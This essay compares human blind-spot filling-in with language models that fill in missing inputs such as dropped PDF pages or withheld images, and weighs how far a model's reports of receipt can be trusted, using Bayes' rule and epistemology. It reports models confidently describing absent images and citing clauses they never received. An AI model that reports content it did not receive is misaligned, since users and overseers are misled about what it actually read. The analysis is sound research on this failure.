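# Filling-in and the reliability of language models' reports about what they received

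## The blind spot, missing inputs and what a model can report

Filling-in is the perception of a continuous surface or pattern across a part of the visual field from which the brain receives no signal. Everyone with working eyes does it, because each retina has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors to detect light. Language models do something that looks similar. When an image, a file or part of a document fails to reach them, they often answer as if it had arrived and make up its contents. If a user then asks whether the model really had the document, it is unclear how reliable the reply is, because made-up content can look just like content the model received.

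### Finding the blind spot

Anyone can find their own blind spot with a pen and a piece of card. The version in Scientific American's *Find Your Blind Spot!* goes roughly like this:

1. Cut a card 2 inches high and 5 inches long. Draw a small shape, at most half an inch wide, at the left edge and another at the right edge.
2. Cover your left eye, hold the card at arm's length and look straight at the left shape. You can still see the right one out of the corner of your eye.
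3. Bring the card slowly towards your face, and keep looking at the left shape. At some distance the right shape vanishes.
4. Draw a straight line across the whole card, through both shapes, and do it again.

The right shape should disappear at around 16 inches. *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) reports that the right eye's blind spot is just under 16 degrees from the point of gaze and nearly 5 degrees wide. Scientific American's *Mind the Gap* compares its size to almost nine full moons.

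When the shape vanishes, the patch takes on the colour of the background instead of leaving a dark hole, as PBS's *Blind spot demonstration #1* (2001) points out. On the card with the line, the shape still vanishes but the line looks unbroken. Most people see it that way, though PBS's *Blind spot demonstration #2* (2001) notes that people vary a lot. What people see with patterns is less predictable. In a classroom protocol from Jonathan Flombaum's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which the video journal JoVE published, people who lost sight of a star in a row of red circles typically reported another red circle there. But Scientific American describes a wallpaper of yellow rings where most people fill the hole of one ring with yellow and see a solid disk, although a guess from the wider pattern would have given them another ring.

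The filled-in patch does not look filled in. A person doing the exercise knows that something is missing only because they drew the shape themselves, or because the shape comes back when they move the card. Paying closer attention to the patch does not reveal the missing shape as long as the eye stays still.

A cat behind a picket fence looks like one whole cat, but the viewer can see the fence blocking the view, whereas nothing visible marks the blind spot. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports that people are not very sure of the parts they complete when an object is partly hidden.

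### How inputs reach a model and how they go missing

A language model receives all its input for an answer as a single sequence, called its context. This includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any files, images and tool results. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Anything in an answer that doesn't come from the context comes from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights.

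Software typically cuts an image into small square patches and encodes each one, so the image takes up a stretch of the sequence, as a paragraph would. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for many of its models. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels makes 1,024 patches, which the company bills as 1,229 tokens on GPT-6 Astra. The model does not receive the original file name or metadata.

Files must be unpacked before a model can read them, and a good deal can go wrong in that step. In a hypothetical case, a user has a twenty-page contract as a PDF and asks a model how much notice either side must give to end it. The answer, ninety days, is in clause 8.2 on page 8. Pages 7 to 9 are scans because the parties signed a revised version of them on paper. The rest is digital text.

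Whether the model receives page 8 depends on how the file is processed. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes a system that gives the model an image of every page, including scans, along with any text it can extract. An agent, meaning a model that works by calling software tools, may receive only the text. Nous Research's *Document Extraction* says that the file-reading tool of its Hermes agent reads only a PDF's text layer, and that scanned pages, common in signed contracts, "silently convert to nothing". The tool puts a warning at the top of its output when more than 20% of the pages, or at least ten pages, yield no text. Here only three of the twenty pages, or 15%, yield no text, so the model gets pages 1 to 6, then page 10, without a warning.

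Other gaps have equally ordinary causes. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* cautions that attaching a recording can succeed even when transcription is unavailable, so an upload can appear to work but deliver nothing usable. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, that product puts only the first 110,000 tokens of a single long document into the context. The rest goes to a search index, and the model receives only the passages that a search returns. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes from earlier sessions, whichever limit comes first. According to Anthropic's help pages in March 2026, Claude processed PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages as text only, so a chart on page 60 of such a file would not have reached the model.

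Software can also shorten conversations. OpenAI gives developers a setting that drops the oldest items when a conversation outgrows the context window (by default, the request fails with an error). Compaction is a gentler method. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version in which the model writes a summary, the software replaces the entire history with it, and Claude continues "as if it were the original conversation history". In Anthropic's example, this reduces nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. OpenAI's version keeps all the user's messages and adds a single compaction item after them. Bugs can also remove parts of a conversation. In *OpenAIConversationsSession loses prior assistant items on gpt-5.4 / gpt-5.5*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described conversations that lost every assistant reply except the latest, with no error.

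Usually, nothing in the sequence marks where material is missing. If pages 7 to 9 are missing, the last token of page 6 sits next to the first token of page 10, just as if nothing had ever been between them. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is why the models they tested were bad at listing deleted lines, even with the full original in front of them. Those models are transformers, which use attention to draw information from other positions in the sequence, and a deleted line has no position to draw from. When the researchers put a placeholder reading "missing line" at each deletion, the scores of three models rose by 42% on average. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because a placeholder also shows where to look, which would make the task easier on almost any account of how models work. The scores are from 2025 and out of date,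 but the point about the input also holds for newer transformers.

Some software marks what it removes. When Anthropic's system clears old tool results to save space, it replaces them with placeholder text, so Claude can tell that something was removed, just as someone looking at a cat behind a fence can see that the fence hides part of it. Markers can also mislead a model into denying that it has something it received. In *Files upload not working*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user suggested that models sometimes deny having a file because an automatic note in the context says no text could be parsed from the PDF. In the thread's example, an image of the page and its contents came straight after the note.

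Without a marker, a model can still infer from the pages it received that something is missing. The contract's page numbers may jump from 6 to 10, a sentence may break off halfway, or clause 12 may refer to "notice under clause 8" when clause 8 is absent. But a clean enough cut leaves no such clues, so the model has no basis for inferring that anything is missing.

The filling-in therefore happens in the model's processing and shows up in its output. The context holds no page 8, so if the answer gives thirty days as the notice period, that figure comes from the other seventeen pages and from what the model learned about contracts in general. But the answer becomes part of the conversation, so on the next turn the context does contain a sentence about page 8, written by the model.

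### What a model can report

Suppose the model replies, "Thirty days' written notice, under clause 8.2 on page 8." The user needs to find out three things, and each calls for a different kind of report.

A report of receipt concerns whether a given input arrived. A source report concerns where the answer came from, such as the document or the model's own knowledge. A sufficiency report concerns whether the model has enough information to settle the question. A model can get one right and another wrong. It may correctly say that thirty days is a guess from common practice but not notice that three pages are missing. Or it may correctly say that the text it has does not settle the notice period, but explain this by saying that the contract does not specify one. The user would then believe that the parties never agreed on a notice period.

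*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests models on such questions directly. A model given two inputs must state which one its answer rests on. If the researchers withhold one, the model must state how far the remaining input determined its answer, and later choose between two statements about whether that input was sufficient. The prompt names the withheld input at this stage, so the model only has to judge how much the gap matters, not notice it. A good judgement is therefore weak evidence that the same model would notice the loss of pages 7 to 9 unprompted.

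A model can report that it received something either explicitly or by implication. "Yes, I have page 8" is an explicit report. The thirty-day answer implies the same thing, since nobody could honestly cite a clause on page 8 without having the page. A user is likely to see an implied report first, because people ask about notice periods and seldom about file transfers.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) sorts replies to questions about a withheld image into three categories. A reply is a substantive answer if it has content but doesn't acknowledge that the image is missing, an explicit decline if it does acknowledge this, and empty if it contains nothing. A substantive answer implies that the model received the image, and a confident description of an image that nobody supplied is called a mirage. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without an image, but also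 for 38% of them with the image present, so an empty reply is a poor indication of whether the model received the image.

Explicit admissions that an input is missing can be rare. *Science Edge Evaluation*, a 2026 benchmark of scientific questions, put 1,116 questions to 28 models without the accompanying images. Only 2,888 of the 31,248 replies, or 9.2%, said explicitly that necessary image evidence was missing. The other replies should not all be counted as false reports of receipt, because some may have hedged in another way.

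### Three senses of "indistinguishable"

A completion is the content a model supplies in place of a missing input. Calling a completion "indistinguishable" from actual input can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A reader may be unable to tell a completion from an answer based on the page itself. The thirty-day reply cites clause 8.2 in the same tone as a reply from a model that had all twenty pages of a contract that does provide for thirty days. Someone who sees only the two replies can't tell which model had the page, but someone with a paper copy of the first model's contract can turn to page 8 and find ninety days.

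It may also be indistinguishable in what the model reports. Suppose the user asks whether page 8 arrived, where the figure came from, and whether the model has enough to be sure. If the replies are the same whether or not the pages were there, they don't help the user tell whether the pages arrived. How much the replies reveal is a matter of degree. Imagine a model that claims to have page 8 in 95 of 100 trials when it has the page and in 60 of 100 when it does not. Its claim is weak evidence that the page arrived, and a single conversation would not show how weak.

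The remaining sense concerns the model's internal state. As a model processes its context, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers at every position in the sequence. The activations must differ with and without pages 7 to 9, if only because the full contract is some 4,500 to 9,000 tokens longer, by Anthropic's estimate of 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens a page. The more useful question is whether, across many documents, some difference in the activations reliably tracks whether the model received the content or made it up, apart from differences in length or topic. If so, someone with access to the activations could detect that page 8 was missing even when the model reports having read it. If there is no such difference, asking the model better questions will not help either, because its reports are computed from the same activations.

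So if nothing inside a model distinguishes a completion from content it received, its reports can't distinguish them either, but the internal difference may still exist when the reports don't show it. This happens in people at the blind spot. Ehinger and colleagues showed them pairs of striped patches, one partly inside the blind spot and one outside it. The two looked alike, and people even leaned towards the filled-in one as the better example of unbroken stripes. Yet the same group had earlier recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that the brain responds differently to filled-in and directly seen content. The brain carried information about the gap that people did not use well in their choices. A model that wrongly claims to have page 8 might also carry unused information that the page is missing, or it might carry none, and its answer about the notice period would read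 the same in both cases.

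## The argument from indistinguishability and when it succeeds

The user with the twenty-page contract can simply ask the model whether page 8 arrived. Suppose the model says yes. There is a short argument that this answer should count for nothing:

1. When part of an input is missing, the model supplies a completion in its place.
2. The completion is the same to the model as real input.
3. A report based only on what is the same in two cases cannot tell the cases apart.
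4. Therefore, when the model reports that it had the input, its report is no evidence that the input arrived.

Scepticism about the senses follows the same pattern. Descartes said he could not rule out that he was asleep in bed, dreaming that he sat by the fire. If the dream could be just like the real experience, it is hard to see how he knew he was sitting there. The argument about models is less sweeping, because someone else can open the file and check what the model received.

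### What each step requires

Premise 1 says only that models fill gaps, so it doesn't require indistinguishability. Models often do fill gaps. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested confidently described absent images over 60% of the time on average. They add that someone who sees only the output cannot tell it from normal visual reasoning. This doesn't establish premise 2, because whatever produces the output may still be able to tell the difference when a reader can't. For example, a person reciting a poem from memory can sound exactly like someone reading it off a page, but still knows that they are reciting.

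Premise 2 requires that no difference in the model's activations reliably tracks whether page 8 arrived. One might try to establish this by arguing that if the model answers yes both with and without the page, it can't tell the cases apart, so they must be the same to it.

That inference fails, for a reason the philosopher Timothy Williamson gives in *Knowledge First*. He imagines a long chain of cases in which nobody can tell any case from its neighbour, although the first and last are easy to tell apart. If being unable to tell two cases apart made them the same in some respect, the first would be the same as the second, the second the same as the third, and so on, until the first was the same as the last, which is absurd. Similarly, if the contract were deleted one word at a time, a model would probably miss most of the single deletions, yet the full contract is plainly not the same to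 it as a blank page. So premise 2 needs evidence from inside the model. *Mirage Probes* (2026), for instance, tests whether a classifier can pick out mirage-like answers from a model's internal representations.

Premise 3 is hard to deny. If a model computes its report from identical states, the report will be the same, apart from the randomness in how models choose their words. But the word "only" matters, because a model that notices the page numbers jump from 6 to 10, or that calls a tool to reopen the file, has evidence besides its completion.

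In practice, the two internal states are unlikely to be either identical or perfectly distinct. Premise 3 then limits how well the model's reports can distinguish the two cases, rather than ruling it out entirely. Suppose the classifier that best separates the cases using the activations outputs "present" for 95% of the contracts that have page 8 and 35% of those that lack it, a gap of 60 percentage points. The model computes its report from the same activations, so the gap in its reports can't exceed 60 points and can easily be smaller.

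The conclusion is about the model's reports, and it is true if the model says "I had it" equally often with and without the input. Premises 2 and 3 would guarantee this, but it can also happen without them, because a model may carry information about the gap and not use it when it answers, as people seem to do at the blind spot. Refuting premise 2 therefore doesn't show that the report is reliable. The user needs to know how often the model says "I had it" when it received the input and how often when it didn't. Anyone who can withhold pages from the model can measure both rates without determining what happens inside it.

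### How far a report shifts the odds

Let *m* be the share of cases in which the input is missing. Let *t* be the rate at which the model says "I had it" when the input was present, and *f* the rate at which it says so when the input was missing. The chance that the input was missing although the model says it had it is then

*m*·*f* / (*m*·*f* + (1 − *m*)·*t*)

The numerator is the share of all cases in which the input is missing but the model claims to have received it. The denominator adds the share in which the model makes that claim truthfully. The formula is an instance of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new data.

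The rule can also be stated in terms of odds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, the odds of a hypothesis after some data equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true divided by their probability if it is false. For the report "I had it", the ratio is *t*/*f*. If *f* = *t*, the ratio is 1 and the report leaves the odds unchanged. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* likewise calls a diagnostic test with a ratio of 1 uninformative.

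Suppose first that a model with *t* = 0.98 receives 1,000 contracts, and that page 8 is missing from 20 of them (2%). If *f* = 0.90, the model claims to have the page for 18 of those 20 and for about 960 of the 980 contracts that contain it. When the model says it had the page, the chance that the page was missing is therefore 18 in 978, or 1.8%, compared with 2% before the user asked. If *f* = 0.10, the chance falls to 0.2%.

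The difference is easier to see if the upload system is worse and 30% of the contracts lack the page. A "yes" from the model with *f* = 0.90 then lowers the chance of a missing page only to 28%, whereas a "yes" from the model with *f* = 0.10 lowers it to 4%.

The same formula gives the chance that the input was missing when the model says "I did not get it", with 1 − *f* in place of *f* and 1 − *t* in place of *t*. The poor model, with *f* = 0.90, reports a missing page in only 2 of the 20 cases where the page is missing, and in about 20 of the 980 where it is present. So when the model reports a page missing, the chance that it really is missing rises from 2% to 2 in 22, or about 9%. Where 30% of pages go missing, the same report raises the chance to about 68%.

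| Chance that the page is missing | *f* = 0.90 | *f* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 2% | 2% |
| After "I had it" | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| After "I did not get it" | 9% | 48% |
| Before asking | 30% | 30% |
| After "I had it" | 28% | 4% |
| After "I did not get it" | 68% | 95% |

The same poor model can therefore give an affirmation that is nearly worthless and a denial that is worth acting on. The affirmation multiplies the odds that the page arrived by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, while the denial multiplies the odds that it is missing by 0.10/0.02, or 5. These ratios depend heavily on *t*. If the model also denied having 10% of the pages it did have, *t* would be 0.90, both ratios would be 1, and neither answer would help the user judge whether the page arrived.

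These figures also show that a report can be usually true without being evidence. With 2% of pages missing, the poor model's "I had it" is true more than 98% of the time, but a printed card reading "I had it" would be right 98% of the time too, because pages usually arrive. The model's denials are wrong about ten times in eleven, yet they are better evidence than its claims of receipt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the total evidence for a hypothesis from the increment that a new piece of data adds, and warns that people who confuse the two commit the base-rate fallacy. A figure for how often a model's reports of receipt are correct combines the two, so without *f* it may reflect only how reliably the upload system delivers pages.

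The missing rate, *m*, depends on what the user knows. Someone who remembers that the parties signed pages 7 to 9 on paper should start from a much higher *m* than someone who thinks the whole PDF is digital text. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on *m*, so a researcher can withhold the page half the time, measure *t* and *f*, and apply the ratio to a product that rarely loses anything. This requires the gaps in the test and the product to be of the same kind. The model may admit that text is missing when a sentence breaks off halfway but not when the cut is clean, and *f* would then differ between the two. It might also differ between an explicit question about page 8 and a question about notice periods, where the model only implies that it received the page.

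Asking the model again provides less evidence than a second independent report, which would multiply the odds a second time. When the user writes "Are you sure?", the model's first answer is already in the context, and a model that tends to stay consistent with itself will say yes again whether or not it has the page.

### Goldman's barns

The formula answers the user's question about evidence, but it leaves open whether a model that correctly says it has page 8 knows that it does. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, gives the classic reason for doubt. Henry is driving in the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. His eyesight is excellent, and most people would say he knows what it is. Then we learn that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road. Henry has not come across one yet, but he would have taken one for a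 barn. Goldman expects us to withdraw the claim that Henry knows.

On Goldman's account, a person knows something only if they can distinguish the actual situation from any relevant alternative in which it is false. The possibility that Henry is looking at a fake existed anyway, but the façades make it relevant. Goldman doesn't settle what counts as relevant in general, and he leans towards the view that the word "know" has no built-in rule for it. He suggests that people are more likely to count an alternative as relevant when it is more probable in the circumstances or when something has just brought it to mind.

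When software passes on only a PDF's text layer, the model is like a driver in barn-façade country. Even if it received every page of a particular contract, the possibility that a page is missing is a relevant alternative, because the software silently drops scanned pages. If the software always sends an image of each page or stops with an error, that possibility is arguably not relevant, and the model may know it received every page even though it can't rule out a missing one.

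A model may have knowledge even if it would also have said "yes" without the page. Goldman rejects the simple test that would rule this out. In his example, Oscar sees a dachshund and believes it is a dog. Wolves frequent the field, and Oscar tends to mistake them for dogs, so he would have believed the same thing if he had seen a wolf. Surely he still knows that the dachshund is a dog. An alternative counts against his knowledge only if it is what Goldman calls a perceptual equivalent, meaning that it would produce an experience that doesn't differ in any way that causally matters to the belief. The wolf is not a perceptual equivalent, because it lacks the long body and droopy ears that are part of why Oscar thinks "dog".

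For a model, then, the cause of the "yes" matters. Suppose the model says yes with page 8 in the context because it draws on the text of clause 8.2, and says yes without the page because it tends to agree that uploads worked. The answers match and *f* is high, but the case without the page is not an equivalent in Goldman's sense, so it doesn't show that the model with the page fails to know. If the tendency to agree produces both answers, the case without the page is an equivalent, and the model doesn't know.

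An internal difference between two cases doesn't help a system tell them apart if it has no effect on the system's answer. In another of Goldman's cases, Sam can't tell Judy from her twin Trudy. Their eyebrows differ, and the difference may show up in what Sam sees, but he has never learned which shape belongs to which twin. Goldman describes a perceiver as a mechanism with two parts, one that turns stimulation into percepts and one that turns percepts into beliefs. Either part can fail to discriminate. Premise 2 is, in effect, the claim that the first part fails in language models. If only the second part fails, the model still has the information, and better training might bring it into the reports.

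Readers who doubt that models have beliefs can still use most of this. Goldman notes that it is natural to say an automatic door "knows" someone is coming. His theory can explain this because the door has a reliable mechanism for detecting whether something is there, even though it would be odd to say that the door has good reasons.

In *Relevant alternatives, perceptual knowledge and discrimination*, Pritchard argues that accounts of this kind also need to distinguish support that favours one possibility over another from the ability to discriminate between them. The distinction may be useful in the contract example because knowing that uploads nearly always work is a reason to favour "page 8 arrived", but it doesn't help anyone tell a successful upload from a failed one.

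### Williamson's good and bad cases

Williamson (2000), in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, challenges a different step in the sceptic's argument. He compares a good case, in which things are as they appear and a person correctly believes, say, that they have hands, with a bad case, in which things appear the same but the belief is false. Everyone agrees that a person in the bad case can't know that they are not in the good case. The sceptic assumes that a person in the good case likewise can't know that they are not in the bad one.

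Williamson denies the symmetry. On the ordinary view, a person in the good case knows that they have hands, and having hands is inconsistent with being in the bad case. A person in the bad case knows less, and nothing they know conflicts with being in the good case. He thinks the word "indiscriminable" obscures this difference. Someone in the bad case can't tell "my present case" from the good case, but the sceptic can't assume that someone in the good case is also unable to tell "my present case" from the bad case, because that is the question in dispute.

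If a clean cut has removed pages 7 to 9 of the contract, nothing in the context conflicts with the contract being complete. But when page 8 is present, the context includes clause 8.2 and its ninety days, which conflicts with the page being missing. So even if a model without the page can't notice the loss, a model with the page may still be able to recognise that it has it.

The sceptic will naturally reply that the evidence is the same in both cases, which is close to premise 2. Williamson reconstructs the best argument for this reply. Suppose the evidence differed. A rational person knows what their evidence is, so a person in the bad case could observe that their evidence was not what they would have in the good case and work out that they were in the bad case. But they can't work that out, so the evidence doesn't differ.

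Williamson rejects the assumption that rational people always know what their evidence is. Someone watching a slow sunrise can't tell their situation at any moment from their situation a millisecond earlier. If they always knew exactly what their evidence was, the argument above would show that their evidence never changed from one millisecond to the next, and so that bright daylight provides the same evidence as pitch darkness. Since that is false, they don't always know what their evidence is.

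The philosopher Richard Fumerton objected that the sunrise example shows only that people can be slightly wrong about their evidence, whereas the bad case requires them to be badly wrong. Williamson answers that evidence in the bad case can be "so radically impoverished that one lacks evidence of its impoverishment". This fairly describes a model that received only seventeen of twenty pages. Its context is thousands of tokens shorter than the full one, but it can't detect this because the evidence it would need is also missing.

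Williamson concedes that the sunrise argument only defeats the case for saying that the evidence is the same in both situations. To show that the evidence differs, he relies on a further thesis, that a person's evidence is simply what they know, and a sceptic has little reason to grant it. His defence is also harder to extend to models. Most of us are already confident that people who look at their hands know they have hands, and Williamson aims to defend that confidence against a clever argument. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence in a model's reports about its context. Those grounds would have to come from tests, and a model that says yes to every question about uploads doesn't know that it has page 8, even when page 8 is in its context.

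Williamson also allows that a person who keeps switching between the good and bad cases may be unable to tell the present case from the case five minutes ago, and may therefore lack knowledge. He insists only that this doesn't show that people who are not switching, or in danger of switching, lack knowledge too. A model behind software that drops 30% of scanned pages is always in danger of switching. His defence is therefore strongest where uploads seldom fail, and there the user had little to worry about. On this point his view is close to Goldman's.

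### What the user can learn from a yes

Even if a model correctly detects that it has page 8, the user may be unable to tell from its report whether the page arrived. The user sees only the report, which may be the same either way.

Williamson's own account of evidence leads to this result. On that account, something is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is part of a person's evidence and makes the hypothesis more probable. The user's evidence is that the model said yes, and this makes it more probable that the page arrived only if *t* is greater than *f*. If the two rates are equal, the asymmetry between the good case and the bad case may help the model, but it does not help the user.

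*Transferring Knowledge* (Graham 2000) gives an almost exact parallel. George can identify Médoc and Chianti by taste without error. He knows that Médoc is a Bordeaux, but he thinks Tuscany is in southern Bordeaux, so he calls Chianti a Bordeaux too. He drinks a Médoc at a party that serves both, and the next day he tells his friend Michael that he had a Bordeaux. George knows this, but according to Graham, Michael does not come to know it, because George would have said the same about a Chianti. At best, Michael learns that the wine was a Bordeaux or a Chianti. Similarly, a user who hears "yes, I have page 8" from a model with a high *f* learns, at best, that the page arrived or that the model filled it in.

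C. A. J. Coady, who defended the view that speakers pass on their knowledge, replied that George is no better off than Michael if we describe his evidence just as loosely, as some taste that he associates with Bordeaux. Graham answered that this description omits the important fact that the wines taste different to George, and that the difference disappears only when he names the region. I think Graham has the better argument. A model would be in George's position if its activations distinguished the two cases but its reports did not.

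The rates that matter to a user also depend on what else the user might have relied on. In another of Graham's cases, the military orders a country's reporters to announce the president's assassination whether or not it happens. One reporter, Andy, would print only the truth. The assassination succeeds, Andy reports it, and Jenny happens to read his paper, though she would have believed any of the others. Graham denies that she comes to know the president was assassinated. A user is in a similar position if their product sends half of all requests to a model with *f* = 0.10 and half to one with *f* = 0.90, without showing which model answered. For that user *f* is 0.50, and a "yes" multiplies the odds by about 2, even when it came from the better model.

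Conversely, a listener can learn something that the speaker doesn't know. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) collects examples. In one, Judy knocks over a statue in a library. Susan sees it happen and tells Bill over the phone that it was Judy, but she would have said the same if it had been Judy's twin, Trudy, who also works there. So Susan doesn't know it was Judy. Bill does, because he was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash, so he can rule her out. Similarly, a user who knows that the software either delivers every page or stops with an error can learn the notice period from the model's answer, even if the model can't distinguish a full contract from one with a gap.

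In such cases, it is enough for someone who wants to know how much notice to give that the speaker's word is a reliable sign. This holds even if, as some philosophers object, the listener is only treating it as one might treat an animal's behaviour before a storm, and isn't really taking the speaker's word.

A third party can also make the sign reliable. In an example from Sanford Goldberg, retold by Graham and Bachman, Mary glances at an opaque carton in Frank's fridge and tells her son that there is milk. Frank empties the carton every morning and puts it back, but today he forgot, so Mary is right but could easily have been wrong. Frank was in the kitchen and would have corrected her if the carton had been empty. Goldberg concludes that the son can come to know there is milk, although Mary didn't know it when she spoke. Software that flagged every page without text would provide the same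 safeguard for the contract. The Hermes tool doesn't, because it gives no warning about three missing pages out of twenty, so the user can't take the lack of a warning as a sign that page 8 arrived.

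## Experiments with people at the blind spot

Testing people at the blind spot is much like withholding page 8 from a model. A researcher who knows exactly where someone's blind spot lies can put the middle of a picture inside it and see whether the person responds any differently.

### Choosing between two striped patches

Ehinger and colleagues did this with round striped patches. Some had uniform stripes, and others had a small inset in the middle with stripes at right angles to the rest. Each patch was 9.6 degrees wide, about twice the width of the blind spot, and the inset was 2.4 degrees wide, about half the blind spot's width. When the researchers centred a patch on the blind spot, any inset fell wholly inside it and vanished. The outer stripes stayed visible and filling-in extended them across the middle, so the patch looked continuous whether or not it had an inset.

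In each trial, one patch appeared to the left of a fixation cross and one to the right, and the person pressed a button to show which was continuous. Shutter glasses let the researchers send each patch to one eye only. They put the left-hand patch in the blind spot by sending it to the left eye, and kept it out by sending it to the right eye, which has no blind spot on that side. The patch seemed to be in the same place either way.

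In the first experiment, when one patch had a visible inset, people picked the other in 98.8% of trials. When both patches lay in blind spots, or neither did, people only slightly favored the left one. The key trials paired a patch in the blind spot with a continuous patch outside it, so both looked continuous.

The best choice in those trials is the patch outside the blind spot, because the person can see all of it and it is certainly continuous. They can see only the outer part of the other patch, and its middle may hold an inset, as it did in some trials. Either patch is a correct answer unless there is an inset, in which case only the outside patch is. Choosing the outside patch is therefore never wrong, however rare the insets are.

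But people can follow this rule only if they have some information about which patch is in the blind spot. The researchers expected that people would either lack that information and split their choices evenly, or have it and choose the patch outside the blind spot more often. Instead, putting a patch in the blind spot made people 15 percentage points more likely to choose it, so someone with no other bias would pick it about 65% of the time rather than 50%.

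Four more experiments followed. The table gives, in percentage points, the lean towards the patch in the blind spot and the lean at comparison locations on the same side of each eye's view. A minus sign means people leaned towards the other patch.

| Experiment | People | Task | Blind spot | Comparison locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Pick the continuous patch | 15.0 | none |
| 2 | 27 | Pick the continuous patch | 12.5 | 6.6 (above) |
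| 3 | 24 | Pick the continuous patch | 13.2 | 2.9 (nearer the cross), 4.8 (further out) |
| 4 | 25 | Pick the patch with the inset | −7.7 | none |
| 5 | 24 of the 25 in experiment 4 | Pick the continuous patch | 14.5 | 5.8 (above) |

The researchers recruited 175 people and analysed data from 100. Of the other 75, 56 failed a screening test that required at least 95% accuracy in saying whether a single patch had an inset. Many of those who failed reported insets in patches that had none, which suggests inattention more than badly mapped blind spots.

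### Other explanations for the lean

The blind spot lies in the outer half of each eye's view, towards the temple. Vision there is somewhat sharper than at the same distance from the centre of gaze on the nose side, which might lead people to favour any patch in the outer half. People did favour such patches slightly at the comparison locations, so part of the original 15 points has nothing to do with filling-in. Across all the experiments except the reversed one, the lean at the blind spot was 13.8 points (95% interval 10.8 to 16.8), which is 9.4 points more than elsewhere in the outer half.

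In the second experiment, the comparison with the location above the blind spot was inconclusive after 18 people, so the researchers tested nine more, as they disclose in the paper. Adding people after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely. But the difference appeared again in experiments 3 and 5, which tested new people.

The journal published the reviewers' objections alongside the paper. One serious objection was that people never see an inset in their blind spot, so over hundreds of trials they might learn that patches there always look continuous and guess accordingly, without trusting the filled-in stripes any more than the real ones. In experiment 5, Ehinger and colleagues tested this by removing the insets from the comparison location above the blind spot, so that people never saw one there either. If people were guessing from learned frequencies, the lean should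 have been as strong there as at the blind spot, but it was less than half as strong.

The reviewers also asked for the reversed task, which became experiment 4. If people had just preferred the patch in the blind spot, they would have picked it in both tasks. When they had to find the inset, they tended to choose the patch outside the blind spot, as they would if the filled-in patch looked to them like the better example of unbroken stripes. This bias was again in the wrong direction, because only the patch in the blind spot could have contained an inset they couldn't see. People with a stronger bias in experiment 4 also tended to have a stronger bias in the opposite direction in experiment 5.

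It is less clear why people favour the patch in the blind spot. One explanation is that the retina around the blind spot sends stronger signals, which filling-in then carries into the middle of the patch. Ehinger and colleagues call this tentative at best, partly because the matching region of the other eye is also unusually sensitive. Their other explanation draws on predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its input and registers an error when the input differs. No input arrives from the blind spot to contradict the prediction, so the filled-in stripes may carry less noise than stripes the eye detects. In the pooled data, people did choose the patch in the blind spot about 10 milliseconds faster, but this analysis was unplanned and only the first experiment showed the effect by itself. The reviewers doubted that predictive coding fitted the results without substantial extra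 assumptions, and Ehinger and colleagues call the explanation "vague and speculative" in the published paper.

There appears to be no direct replication from another laboratory. The nearest support comes from *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot* (Revina and Maus, 2020), which tested whether filling-in is unusual there. Revina and Maus showed 59 people moving striped bars and asked which of two had more stripes in total. A bar could pass through the blind spot, or through an artificial gap of the same size at the same distance from the point of gaze. People who see stripes continue across a gap should overestimate the total, and participants did so more at the blind spot than at the artificial gap. The method is useful because nobody had to judge whether they were filling anything in, but it measures only how strong the filling-in is, not how much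 people trust it.

### What the choice says about people's reports

People could not lean toward the filled-in patch unless something about where a patch came from affected their choice. The two patches are not quite the same to the person, even though they look alike. An onlooker who knew that one of the two was in the blind spot could use the person's choice to guess which. At 64 choices against 36, the odds would be about 1.8 to 1 that the person had picked the filled-in patch. The person does not benefit from the difference in this way. Goldman's Sam never learned which eyebrows went with which twin, whereas people at the blind spot behave as if they had learned the match the wrong way round.

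The experiments don't show that people would say they had received a signal from the blind spot, because nobody asked them. They had to choose between two patches, which a person can do on a faint inclination without believing anything about either patch. They also didn't rate their confidence, so the claim in the paper's title that humans treat filled-in percepts as "more real" goes somewhat beyond what the researchers measured. And most of each patch placed over the blind spot was visible, so people were judging a mixture of seen and filled-in stripes.

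### The centre of vision in the dark

People have a second blind area in very dim light. The fovea, the small central part of the retina that people use for reading, then sends no usable signal because it has no rods, the receptors that work at night. Gloriani and Schütz (2019), in *Humans Trust Central Vision More Than Peripheral Vision Even in the Dark*, used this gap to test how much people trust filled-in content.

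The experimenters dimmed a screen with filters until only rods could respond, and gave people 20 minutes to adapt. Two striped patches then appeared one after the other for 300 milliseconds each. In the middle of each patch, an area 0.7 degrees wide had stripes that either continued the surrounding ones or crossed them. A patch could appear at the point of gaze, or 4 or 8 degrees to the side. Half the people had to pick the continuous patch and half the discontinuous one, so that a general preference for one position would not be mistaken for trust in what they saw there. The analysis covered 22 people.

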